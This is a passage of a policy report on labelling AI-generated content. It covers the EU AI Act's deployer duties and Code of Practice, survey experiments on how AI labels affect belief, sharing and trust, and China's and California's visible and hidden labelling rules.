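The Code requires signatories to keep few records. Media organisations that already follow editorial standards under media law can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must have a written policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and describes their review staff and procedures. Bontcheva and colleagues state that signatories don't have to document the review of each text. A hospital that publishes AI-drafted health advice would therefore need to show that it has a working review process, but not who checked a particular page.

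### What the label looks like

Under Article 50(5), a visible label must appear by the time each new viewer is first exposed to the content, so a label that only the first audience sees is not enough. The label must also be clear, so a sentence in the terms of use or several menus deep doesn't count.

Under the Code, the main element of the label is the capital letters "AI", unless national language law requires a translation. Deployers can use a free EU icon or make an equivalent. The label must be noticeable without a click and should normally be part of the content itself. The Code suggests placing it in the top right corner of a picture or video. In text, it can go near the headline.

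A video needs the label at the start and after any advertising break. Where possible, the label should also appear at regular intervals, because people may join late or see only a clip. For audio, the deployer must include a short spoken notice at the start, in English or the language of the recording. A podcast with a cloned voice might open with "The voice in this episode was generated by AI" and repeat the notice after each interruption.

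The Code also encourages, but does not require, signatories to add a second layer indicating whether AI "generated" or "modified" the content. This can be a word beside the letters or a more detailed note that people can open, for example one explaining that AI replaced a face. The EU offers icons with these words and a plain one without them. In user tests in several member states, people noticed and understood the versions with words significantly better. This gives deployers a good reason to choose an icon with words, and makes it hard to see why the Code leaves the words optional.

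A deployer must still disclose a deepfake in a work that is evidently art, satire or fiction, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A streaming service could put a note beside the film, and a gallery could put one on the ticket or in the exhibition leaflet. The Code also mentions end credits, which is odd because the same provision requires disclosure by the audience's first exposure to the deepfake, so a cautious film-maker would put the notice at the beginning.

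### Four cases

Suppose a regional newspaper has a chatbot draft an article on the town council's budget. An editor checks the figures against the council's documents, corrects a paragraph and approves the article. The article needs no label because an editor has reviewed it and the newspaper is legally responsible for it. If the website then adds an AI-written summary that nobody checks, the summary must be labelled. A realistic AI-generated picture of the council meeting must also be labelled, even if the editor approved it, because the editorial exemption covers only text.

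The owner of an automated site that publishes articles on EU policy without human review must label each article. The owner could lawfully remove the labels only if someone who understands EU policy checked every article, which would cost much of the money the automation saves. Publishing an editorial policy or paying someone to correct the grammar would not be enough.

An advertising agency might generate a video of a famous footballer enjoying a new soft drink. The video needs a visible label even if the footballer has agreed, because viewers would wrongly believe that the scene took place. The agency is normally the deployer. The drinks company isn't one if it only ordered the advertisement and left decisions about AI to the agency.

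The agency probably can't use the lighter regime for creative work if its video simply shows the footballer praising the drink. PPC Land (2026) reports that this regime excludes persuasive commercial content, though the final Guidelines are slightly less strict. According to Covington, the May draft excluded content with a "primarily" informative or commercial purpose. The final version excludes content that is "exclusively" informative or commercial, and the Commission accepts that some advertisements may be evidently creative. Under either regime, a label doesn't replace the footballer's consent.

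Someone who makes a deepfake of the prime minister falling off a bicycle and posts it as a joke doesn't have to label it if the activity is purely personal. If they go on to run a comedy channel that earns a regular income, they become a deployer and must label new deepfakes, though the lighter regime applies to obvious satire. A broadcaster that shows the original clip isn't a deployer, because it didn't use the AI system, but other media rules may require it to tell viewers that the clip is a deepfake.

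### Objections and replies

Advertisers and publishers can object that the Commission reads the word "existing" too broadly. Covington noted that under the draft, a deepfake need not resemble any actual, recognisable person or thing. The final version keeps this approach and adds only that the subject must be plausible. An invented model in an invented kitchen may therefore need a label if viewers would think she was real.

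In the Commission's defence, pictures of invented people can mislead viewers just as pictures of real people can. A fraudster can collect donations with a picture of flood victims who never existed. This argument is strong on the law's purpose but weaker on its wording, and the Court of Justice could still choose a narrower reading.

The Commission's examples of deepfakes in creative works include AI-generated music that resembles an existing artist's style, although musicians have always imitated one another. The burden in this case is small, because a line in the accompanying notes may be enough. The rules are harder on deadpan satire, which works only if people briefly believe it. The lighter disclosure rules apply only when the satire is evident, so an ambiguous video needs a full label that gives away the joke. The Commission justifies this strictness by the risk of misinformation, and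 a clip can easily lose its context when people share it.

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that the editorial exemption is too generous. WITNESS (2026) warns against letting the exemptions for reviewed text and for creative or satirical deepfakes become loopholes. *AI-generated journalism* (2024), which surveyed a representative sample of the Dutch population, argued that Article 50 risked doing too little to protect news readers from manipulation.

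Publishers can reply that a reader gains more from an editor who has checked the facts and a company that can be sued than from an "AI" icon. This is convincing if the review took place, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. *Who has to say it was AI?* (2026), from the Media and Journalism Research Center, points out that an article without a label may have been written by a person, fall outside the rule or qualify for the exemption.

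Even without a log of each review, an authority can use staffing to help judge whether articles were properly reviewed. Two editors who supposedly review 200 AI-drafted articles in an eight-hour day have less than five minutes for each, which would rarely be enough to check the facts in a report on a court case. An authority could reasonably ask such a publisher for more evidence than a written policy.

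Critics can also argue that there will be too many labels. Deployers risk a fine if they omit a required label but lose little by adding an unnecessary one, so cautious companies may put the icon on everything. The same icon would then appear on a picture of a riot that never happened and on a harmless portrait. The exclusions for minor edits and reviewed text should limit this, but only if companies use them. Requiring the word "generated" or "modified" would help people tell the two pictures apart, but it wouldn't reduce the number of labels.

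WITNESS objects that deployers, like providers, only have to disclose that AI was involved, and can leave out the content's fuller history. It also points out that people often make and share non-consensual intimate images privately, where deployers' duties don't apply, and that a label would do little for the victim. Those cases need laws that get the images removed and give victims redress.

### What publishers and advertisers have done since August

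By 18 November, 219 organisations had signed the Code's section for deployers, more than twice as many as had signed the section for providers. They include the advertising group Dentsu, several McCann agencies, the jeweller Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania, according to the European Commission. Most of the news publishers on the list are Lithuanian or Greek, such as Delfi, 15min and Dimokratia. Other publishers may see little reason to sign, since the editorial exemption is in the Act and applies whether or not they sign the Code.

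Advertisers have been working out who is responsible for the label. In July, Google added a setting for AI labels to five of its advertising products, which PPC Land says shifts the duty towards advertisers. On 16 September, the online advertising association IAB Austria and a law firm published a guide. Rijo (2026), in *Agencies, not clients, usually carry AI label duty, IAB Austria guide says*, reports that it places the duty mainly on agencies. But a brand that chooses the AI tool or writes the prompts can also become a deployer, as can a publisher that uses AI to personalise advertisements. The guide recommends that contracts specify who decides on labelling, who applies the label and who bears the cost if it is left out.

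The Austrian guide is stricter than the Commission's Guidelines about old advertisements. It exempts content made before 2 August only until someone publishes or serves it again. Rijo notes that, read literally, this could happen every time a website shows an existing advertisement to another visitor. Under the Guidelines, deepfakes made before that date don't need a label even if they are published later, although the rule does cover older text published later. An agency that follows the Austrian guide may therefore label pictures and videos that the Guidelines don't require it to label.

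Some newsroom software now helps publishers claim the editorial exemption. Labrador CMS, a publishing system, records when a journalist edits an AI-drafted text, so the publisher has evidence if a regulator asks. This goes further than the Code, but a log of edits alone doesn't prove that the journalist checked the facts. The system also offers labels for readers, which publishers outside the EU can turn off.

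There is little evidence yet of how often publishers label AI-written text. MJRC has begun a study of newsrooms in Hungary, Romania and Germany that compares what the newsrooms tell readers with what they say they do internally. The researchers don't use AI detectors or judge whether a newsroom complies. They planned a first report for November 2026 and intend to follow the same outlets through 2027.

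## What labels do to the people who see them

The EU's labelling rules assume that people who know AI made a picture can decide how far to trust it. For this to work, viewers have to notice the label, accept that AI was involved, believe the content less if it is misleading, and perhaps decide not to share it. A label that works at one step may not work at the next. Someone could see an "AI" icon on the Maduro picture, accept the label, still correctly believe that US forces had seized him, and share the picture because it was dramatic.

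Most of the evidence comes from online survey experiments in which some people see a post with a label and others see the same post without one. Labels usually convince people that AI was involved and make them believe the content slightly less. They have less effect on what people say they would share.

### Noticing the label and accepting it

Researchers know least about whether people notice labels, because they usually put them where they are hard to miss. *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues, 2025) reports on online discussions with 18 people in the US and the EU, many of whom had never noticed AI labels, even on platforms that already used them. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), some participants said they had at first missed the label, a small banner below an image,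 although they had only one post to look at.

People who see a label on a text usually believe it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an argument, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, in favor of a policy. Of those whose copy named an AI as the author, 94.6% believed the label. Among people who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written the text, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure.

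With video, people rely more on their own eyes. In three experiments, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026, *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*) warned some viewers just before a video that it was a deepfake. Between 60% and 82% of these viewers, depending on the experiment, then judged it fake. Fewer than half of those who did so cited the warning as a reason, and more cited something in the video, such as a visual defect. As generators improve and the defects disappear, more viewers may reject a correct label because the video looks real to them.

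### Believing what the content says

Several experiments measured whether a label makes people doubt the content. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) used true and false news headlines, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) had British adults read an article on universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence attributing the article to ChatGPT.

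Wittenberg and colleagues used AI-made images that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading, such as one of Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed Instagram users in Germany six AI-made or AI-altered images and six real news photographs, and asked them whether each event had happened.

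The table compares people who saw an AI label with people who saw the same material without one. "No clear change" means the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

| Experiment | Participants and material | Belief in the content | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi, study 1 | 1,976 in the US, 16 headlines | Down 0.21 on a 6-point scale | No clear change (down 0.12) |
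| Altay and Gilardi, study 2 | 3,003 in the US and UK, 10 headlines | Down 0.12 on a 6-point scale | No clear change (down 0.10) |
| Wang and colleagues | 3,861 in Britain, one article | Down 0.16 on a 5-point scale | Not measured |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, experiment 1 | 3,223 in the US, one misleading image each | Down 0.14 standard deviations | No clear change (down 0.04) |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | 877 in Germany, 12 posts | Down 0.27 standard deviations | Not measured |
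| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 in the US, one policy argument | No clear change | No clear change |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. A fall of 0.14 standard deviations would move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 44th percentile, and a fall of 0.27 would move them to about the 39th. Both shifts are small. Höltervennhoff and colleagues, who also surveyed 1,354 people in the US and the EU, found that people correctly rejected 82.1% of false claims that came with AI-made images when the images had no labels, and 84.9% when they did.

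The British study is the best evidence that the effect extends to the general public, because it drew its participants from a random sample of addresses, while most of the others recruited volunteers from online panels. The study also found that the label slightly reduced people's interest in learning about basic income but not their support for it.

Gallegos and colleagues found much the same when they measured support for a policy before and after people read an argument for it. Reading the argument raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The increase with an AI label differed by 0.11 points from the increase with no label. Given the margin of error, the label could have removed at most about a fifth of the argument's effect. However, the label described the author as an "expert AI model", which may have impressed readers more than a plain "AI" icon would.

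Some earlier work suggests the opposite. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments to be less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a person. But people may rate an argument poorly and still be swayed by it, so measuring their views before and after they read it is a better test of persuasion. Comparing AI-labeled text with unlabeled text would also better show the effect of a law that requires labels only on AI output.

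Labels may change how people respond to pictures more than to arguments, because a picture's value as evidence depends on how it was made. A photograph of an arrest is evidence that the arrest took place, but it loses most of that value if AI made it. Readers can weigh the reasons in an argument for paying college athletes no matter who wrote it.

### Deepfakes that still persuade

By that reasoning, a deepfake confession should have no influence on viewers who know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky tested this with videos they made, so that nobody could have seen them before. In the first two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, a fictional local official appeared to admit taking a bribe. In the third, with 223 people in the UK, a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat.

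Before the video, some viewers saw a specific warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others saw a general warning that deepfakes exist. Some viewers saw a real recording of an actor reading the same script. The table shows the share of each group in the second and third experiments who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

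| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real recording | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

The specific warning helped a good deal, but about half of the warned viewers still relied on the deepfake. Only 10.4% judged the official guilty from a version with noise over the incriminating words. Among warned viewers who said they knew the video was fake, 45% to 54% still used it to conclude that the person was guilty.

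The groups were small, with 34 to 60 people in each. Clark and Lewandowsky also accept that the fictional set-up may have confused people. Viewers knew only what the experiment showed them about the official, so some may have treated the video as a clue to the story even though it was fake. In real life, they could have looked for other reports.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a similar pattern in two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Some participants watched a deepfake video in which a witness to a fictional hit-and-run accused a local politician of being the driver. A warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but warned viewers still thought the politician guiltier than people who had seen no video did.

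In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The introduction changed the guilt ratings more than the deepfake warning did, although the witness's character should be irrelevant if the witness never said the words. Even together, the warning and the fraud convictions only about halved the video's effect. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike gaps in their account of an event, so they keep using a discredited explanation when nobody offers a better one. If that is right, a fact-checker should explain what happened as well as label the fake.

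### Sharing

Doubting a post may not stop someone from sharing it, since people share things for many reasons, including amusement. Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments, the second with 4,356 participants. In both, the label "AI-generated" had no clear effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on a post, though in the first, the labels "Manipulated", "False" and "Artificial" reduced sharing and liking. When headlines had no labels, Altay and Gilardi's American participants were slightly more willing to share false ones than true ones, even though they rated the true ones as much more accurate.

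AI labels may reduce sharing by too little for most studies to detect. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which had 11,044 participants across two experiments, labels reduced willingness to share political news posts. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* reports on a 2025 experiment with 911 people, which found that labels helped people recognise AI content but found no significant change in liking, commenting or sharing.

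### True content that people believe less

An AI label describes how content was made, but people often take it as a warning about accuracy. Altay and Gilardi found that the label lowered belief in true headlines about as much as in false ones. Belief fell by a similar amount when they put the label on headlines that people had written. In a survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people were also less likely to accept true claims illustrated with AI-made images if the images were labeled. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same problem with political news.

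A Chinese study found that AI labels lowered trust in accurate posts and raised it in false ones. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes the experiment, in which Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang showed 433 people posts about food safety and disease in the style of the social network Weibo. The increased trust in false posts differs from the results of the experiments on misleading images, where labels reduced belief. The increase may be specific to health advice in text, which some readers might consider more objective if a machine wrote it, but one study of eight posts is too little evidence to be sure.

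Altay and Gilardi's second study helps explain why people distrust true content labeled "AI-generated". Some participants were told the label meant that AI had improved the style of a journalist's article, others that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources, and others that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label reduced belief only among people given the third definition or none, so people apparently assume that AI did everything unless they are told otherwise.

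Familiarity with generative AI may also reduce the effect. Wang and colleagues first gave half of their participants a short explanation of the technology and its use in the news. Their figures imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points in this group and about 0.24 in the other. They ran the survey in mid-2024, when many people had heard little about generative AI, so the effect may be smaller today.

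Readers may be right to trust labelled articles a little less. The AI Act exempts articles that an editor has reviewed, so a required label often means that nobody has properly checked the text. That lower trust is less fair to a newspaper that checks its AI-drafted articles and labels them anyway. Such a newspaper would do better to write "AI drafted this article and our health editor checked it" than just "AI".

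### Unlabelled content that seems more authentic

If some AI pictures carry labels, people may assume that a picture without one is real. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect. It resembles the implied truth effect, in which fact-checkers' warnings on some false stories make people more likely to believe false stories that have no warning.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether labelling some images makes people believe unlabelled ones more, by labelling only three of the six AI images that each person saw. On a scale from 0 to 1, belief in the unlabelled images rose by 0.019, while belief in the labelled ones fell by about 0.09. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect on headlines in either of their studies. This may be because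 people are more used to judging the authenticity of pictures than of headlines.

The German figures allow a rough comparison of benefit and harm for a platform that labels 33 of every 100 AI images, the rate Indicator found across five platforms in October 2025. The labels would lower belief by a total of about 3.0 points across the 33 images and raise it by about 1.3 points across the other 67. On these figures, labelling would do more good than harm until unlabelled AI images outnumbered labelled ones by about five to one.

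That calculation leaves out real photographs, for which greater trust is good if the photograph isn't misleading. Most of the increase in the German study seemed to be for real photographs, and the increase for unlabelled AI images alone was small enough to be chance. But a real photograph can also mislead, for example if someone presents a picture of an old flood as recent. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people were more likely to believe false claims with human-made images when other posts had AI labels. They suggest that people either took the missing label as a sign of truth or focused so much on spotting AI that they overlooked older forms of deception. AI labels can't solve this problem, because it would be inaccurate to put one on a real photograph.

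### The liar's dividend

The spread of deepfakes also gives people an excuse to dismiss real evidence as fake, a benefit called the liar's dividend. A politician filmed taking a bribe can claim that AI made the video, and the claim is plausible because AI can make such videos.

In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, when a false warning described the real recording of the official as a deepfake, the share of viewers who judged the official guilty based on the recording fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. In the third experiment, the share for the influencer fell only from 83.3% to 78.9%, and the difference in average guilt ratings could have been due to chance. A false claim of fakery can therefore weaken real evidence, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and most viewers still believed the recordings.

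The general warning also lowered viewers' average rating of the official's guilt in the real recording from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, though it didn't make them significantly more likely to think the recording was fake. A liar may therefore be able to create doubt just by reminding people that deepfakes exist, without convincing anyone that a particular video is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using general warnings at all.

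An earlier experiment, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, warned people that at least one of the five videos they were about to see was a deepfake. Only 21.6% flagged just the fake, and nearly half flagged more than one video, which means they wrongly suspected at least one real video.

These experiments don't fully reproduce the liar's dividend, because the warnings seemed to come from a neutral source. A politician accused of bribery has an obvious motive to call a real video fake, which should make many viewers more sceptical of the claim. Loyal supporters may be less sceptical and welcome any reason to ignore the video.

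Accurate labels might make it harder for a politician to dismiss a real recording as fake. If nearly all AI videos had labels, the politician would have to explain why the recording had none. The implied authenticity effect, in which people take unlabelled content to be real, would then help an honest witness. But most AI content is still unlabelled, so the politician can say the platform missed this one too.

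### The penalty for admitting AI use

A label can also change what people think of the content's creator. Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement* summarises research based on a million TikTok posts and eight experiments. Posts that people knew were made with AI received 7–8% fewer likes. People thought the creators had put in 15.6% less effort and felt 14.5% less connected to them.

The TikTok data alone couldn't show that the label caused the loss, because labelled posts may differ from others in quality or subject. The experiments help rule out that explanation, since engagement fell even when quality was the same. The drop disappeared when people thought the AI tool was complex and took effort to use. The newsletter therefore advises creators to explain their work, for example by mentioning the 20 minutes they spent on a picture.

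According to Sherlock Communications, a study in the journal *Electronic Markets* found that people reacted more negatively when AI seemed to have done most of the creative work. A researcher quoted in Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* suggests that AI can weaken content that relies on authenticity or emotion. A label would presumably do more harm to a photographer's tribute to a dead friend than to a diagram of a gearbox.

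Professional advisers may face a similar penalty. In one experiment described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, people rated an adviser as less competent once they learned it was an AI, but they thought no less of the advice and were just as willing to use it. In another, people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. A lawyer who uses AI to produce good advice may therefore lose some of the client's respect by disclosing it.

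Labels give people a reason to hide their use of AI, because creators who disclose it lose likes or standing while competitors who say nothing don't. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling on social media, notes that lower engagement could discourage disclosure. A rule requiring everyone to disclose reduces this disadvantage, but only if authorities or platforms catch enough violators. Automatic labels based on metadata or watermarks would also help, because they depend less on the creator's honesty.

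### Choosing the words and the place

The best wording depends on what the label is for. Wittenberg and colleagues found that "AI-generated" was much better than "Misleading" at helping people understand how an image was made. But "Manipulated" reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations, about twice as much as "AI-generated". In their second experiment, labeling an image as AI-generated and potentially misleading reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. In Germany, by contrast, adding a warning that the post might be misleading made almost no difference.

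A "False" label works better still for headlines. Altay and Gilardi found that it had more than three times the effect of an AI label, averaged over belief and sharing. A platform that knows a picture is a hoax should say so, and use the AI label only to explain how the picture was made. Labeling something false takes more work, because a person usually has to check the claim, whereas software can add an AI label automatically.

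For harmless or accurate content, the label should specify what AI did. "AI removed the background" would probably cause less needless distrust than "AI", although Altay and Gilardi tested definitions that people read beforehand, not longer labels. Publishers therefore have another reason to choose the EU icons with the word "generated" or "modified". Vague labels can also be uninformative. Meta changed "Made with AI" to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their pictures, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues question how much people can still learn from the new wording.

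Most people in the survey thought that users would lose trust in a labelling system if they noticed mistakes, and one person in the discussions said they would stop trusting it after a single error. Platforms that apply labels automatically should therefore offer a quick way to correct them.

The label should be on the content or appear before it, since some people missed even a banner directly below a single image. A full-screen notice that viewers must dismiss would be harder to miss, and might suit a realistic video of a politician during an election. It would be a nuisance on every AI-made cartoon, and people who had to dismiss dozens of notices a day would probably stop reading them.

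Many of these effects are probably weaker in real feeds. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning by itself for at least five seconds, which may be longer than someone scrolling on a phone spends on a whole post. Several of the experiments also hid the account name, which in real life may influence belief more than a label does. What people say they would share may differ from what they do share, and a single session can't show whether they start ignoring labels after seeing hundreds.

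Platforms could answer many of these questions with their own data. A social network could randomly vary the wording or position of its AI labels, just as Google applied its text watermark to a random share of Gemini queries, and measure how often people open, report and share the posts. To measure belief, it would still have to ask some users what they thought had happened.

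## Other laws: China's double label and California's disclosure rules

Governments disagree about whether the law should require labels that people can see. China has required them since 1 September 2025, together with a hidden label in the file. On 2 August 2026, California began requiring companies to offer a visible label, but it dropped the requirement less than two months later. It now relies on hidden marks, which large platforms must reveal to viewers from 2027. China and California both give platforms duties that the EU's AI Act doesn't.

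### China's visible label

China's internet, industry, police and broadcasting regulators jointly issued the labelling rules, according to OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*. The rules cover text, pictures, audio, video and virtual scenes (*Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, AGORA English translation, 2025).

A service must add a visible label if its output could mislead or confuse the public, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*. This goes well beyond deepfakes. China's national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), lists chatbots, writing tools, voice cloning, face swapping and generators of pictures, music and video among the typical cases. It also specifies the form of the label:

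| Content | Form of the label | Position and size |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small "AI" tag | At the start, at the end or at a suitable point between |
| Picture | Words | At an edge or corner, with letters at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken words, or the rhythm short-long, short-short | At the start, at the end or at a suitable point between |
| Video | Words | At an edge or corner of the opening frames, the same size as for pictures, for at least two seconds |

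Under China's rules, the rhythm used to label audio is Morse code for "AI", which few listeners will recognise. A label in words must include "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, plus "generated" or "synthesised". The EU's Code makes that second word optional.

On a picture 1,000 pixels square, the letters must be at least 50 pixels high. Like the generators' own corner stamps, the label is hard to read in a thumbnail and easy to crop off. A clip from the middle of a video may have no label, because the standard requires one only at the start.

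In China, if a service lets people download or export its output, the file must also contain the visible label. A user may ask for a copy without one, and the company can provide it if its service agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling. The company must keep the relevant logs for at least six months, which could also help the authorities trace an unlabelled picture to the person who requested it. OpenAI and Google, by contrast, sold output without a visible mark to their highest-paying subscribers.

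China's rules require anyone who posts AI content to declare it and use the platform's labelling function. They also forbid maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels, or providing tools for doing so. Anyone who released a Sora watermark remover would therefore have risked breaking the law in China, whereas the EU's Code restricts such tools only for its signatories.

### China's hidden label and the platforms' checks

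The hidden label is a metadata field called "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. It contains a code for the content's status, the name or code of the company that generated it, and a number unique to that item. The Measures encourage companies to add a watermark as well but don't require one, so a screenshot can remove the only compulsory hidden label.

The field is also easier to forge than Content Credentials. The standard allows a digital signature but doesn't require one, so a forger could write the AI code into a real photograph's metadata. China relies more on punishing forgers than on cryptography to prevent this. A file may have only one such label, so the field can't record a history of edits as Content Credentials do.

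In China, platforms must check the metadata of uploads. If the metadata contains an AI label, the platform must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no such label but the uploader declares that AI made the content, the platform must warn that it may be AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it must describe the content as suspected AI content. In each case, the platform must also add its own name or code and a content number to the metadata.

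This system could catch many fakes that would get no label under the EU's rules. If the man in Spain had posted his Maduro picture on a Chinese platform, even with the Gemini sign cropped off, the platform would have had to check the metadata and add a warning if it found other signs of AI.

Platforms may have to rely on fallible classifiers to apply the "suspected" label, so some genuine videos could receive it. If a platform received 10 million genuine videos a day and wrongly suspected 1% of them, it would put a misleading label on 100,000. The Measures don't give uploaders a way to contest the label. A false suspicion could be especially harmful for footage of an accident or an abuse of power, since Clark and Lewandowsky found that a false deepfake warning can weaken belief in a real recording.

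Before listing an app, app stores must ask whether it offers generative AI and, if so, check its labelling materials. The Measures set no fines and leave penalties to existing laws.

In February 2026, Yu Yonghe of the Cyberspace Administration of China argued that labelling had made AI content identifiable and traceable in practice, according to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). But Yu's bureau helps run the system, so this is weak evidence that companies comply. An independent count of labels, like Indicator's, would be much stronger.

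### California's hidden disclosure

California passed its AI Transparency Act (SB 942) in 2024. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the start to August 2026 and added duties for platforms and camera makers. On 30 September 2026, another amendment, SB 1000, rewrote much of the law with immediate effect, so advice written for companies in August is partly out of date.

The original *AI Transparency Act* (California Business and Professions Code, 2024) covered companies whose generators were publicly accessible in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 (reproduced in CalMatters, 2026) removes that threshold, so a student who builds an online image generator with 200 visitors a month now has the same basic duties as OpenAI.

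The company must put a hidden disclosure in every picture, video or audio recording that its system creates or alters. The disclosure must include:

- the company's name
- the system's name and version
- the time and date
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it

Minor changes such as cropping, resizing or adjusting the colour don't count. Marks are less informative when harmless edits carry them too, and this exclusion should prevent some of those cases.

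The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", as far as technically feasible. Metadata alone would probably not meet that test. A watermark is harder to remove but may not hold all the information. SynthID-O's 136 bits, for example, would hold only 17 ordinary characters. The law therefore allows a link to a permanent web page, so a watermark could contain a short reference to the full record. Many companies will probably use both metadata and a watermark, as the EU's Code requires for files.

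The unique identifier creates a privacy risk. Rounding the time of creation to the day would do little to protect a satirist if the file also had a number that the company could match to an account. The law bars the checking tool from revealing a person's information without their consent, but it doesn't stop a company from keeping its own record of who generated which item.

### Why California dropped the visible label

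From 2 August, companies also had to let users add a clear visible label that was very hard to remove. SB 1000 deleted this requirement. The bill's sponsor, Senator Josh Becker, argued that visible labels imply that labelled content is suspect and everything else is authentic, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). The legislature also found that visible and hidden information can conflict, which damages trust.

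Becker's worry has some support, but the effect Pawelczyk and colleagues found on unlabelled images was too small to justify abandoning visible labels altogether. A stronger reason to drop this requirement is that it probably achieved little, since anyone planning to deceive people would have declined the label.

### The free checking tool and the penalties

Each company must offer a free public tool that checks whether its system made or altered a picture, video or recording. The tool must accept uploaded files and web addresses, and other software must be able to use it without opening the company's website. It must also show any information it finds about the system that made the content. SB 1000 lets a company send users to another organisation's tool instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). That will help the student with 200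 visitors, who could adopt an existing mark and its checker.

California's law doesn't cover text, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out, so it can't be why Anthropic began to watermark Claude's writing. If someone in San Francisco used ChatGPT to write the Reddit hoax, the law wouldn't require OpenAI to mark any of it. Leaving text out avoids the weak detection and false accusations that come with text watermarks, but it lets fake reviews and fraudulent emails go unmarked.

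The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that went a year without a checking tool could owe about $1.8 million. The law doesn't specify whether 1,000 unmarked pictures in one day count as one violation or 1,000. Only the state's attorney general and local government lawyers can sue for these penalties. A person fooled by an unmarked fake can't sue under this law, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

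Companies that license their generators must tell licensees about these duties. If a company learns that a licensee has broken the marking system, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a formal notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the marking system or stop using the generator. But the company doesn't have to look for violations, so it may never learn that a licensee has disabled the mark.

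### Platforms, model hosts and cameras

California plans to tell viewers about AI content mainly through platforms. From 1 January 2027, social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users must check content for provenance data and use it to show users whether AI made or substantially altered the content, and which system did so. As far as technically feasible, platforms may not knowingly remove the data when people upload, view or download the content. Another amendment of 30 September, AB 2713, sets out the final version of these duties (reproduced in CalMatters, 2026).

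If platforms comply, this should end the stripping of credentials that The Washington Post found. But they only have to handle data that works with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. Content Credentials should qualify, but a company's private watermark may not. A platform may therefore have no duty to check for SynthID in a screenshot that has lost its credentials but still contains the watermark.

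Starting in January, websites that let people download AI models also may not knowingly offer a system that doesn't add the required hidden disclosure. The rule goes further than the EU's, which don't cover developers who publish only a model's weights. It could push developers of open models towards built-in watermarks like Stable Signature, though users could still remove them.

Under the last requirement, new models of cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028 must be able to record the maker, the device and the time, with this feature on by default. The committee describes the overall plan as labelling AI content "fake", labelling much real content "real", and displaying both labels prominently. That wording is unfortunate, because provenance doesn't show whether content is true. The default could greatly increase the share of genuine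 pictures with a record, but a witness who films the police would need to know how to turn the feature off.

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. A law that requires a label can therefore be challenged as compelled speech, even if the label is accurate.

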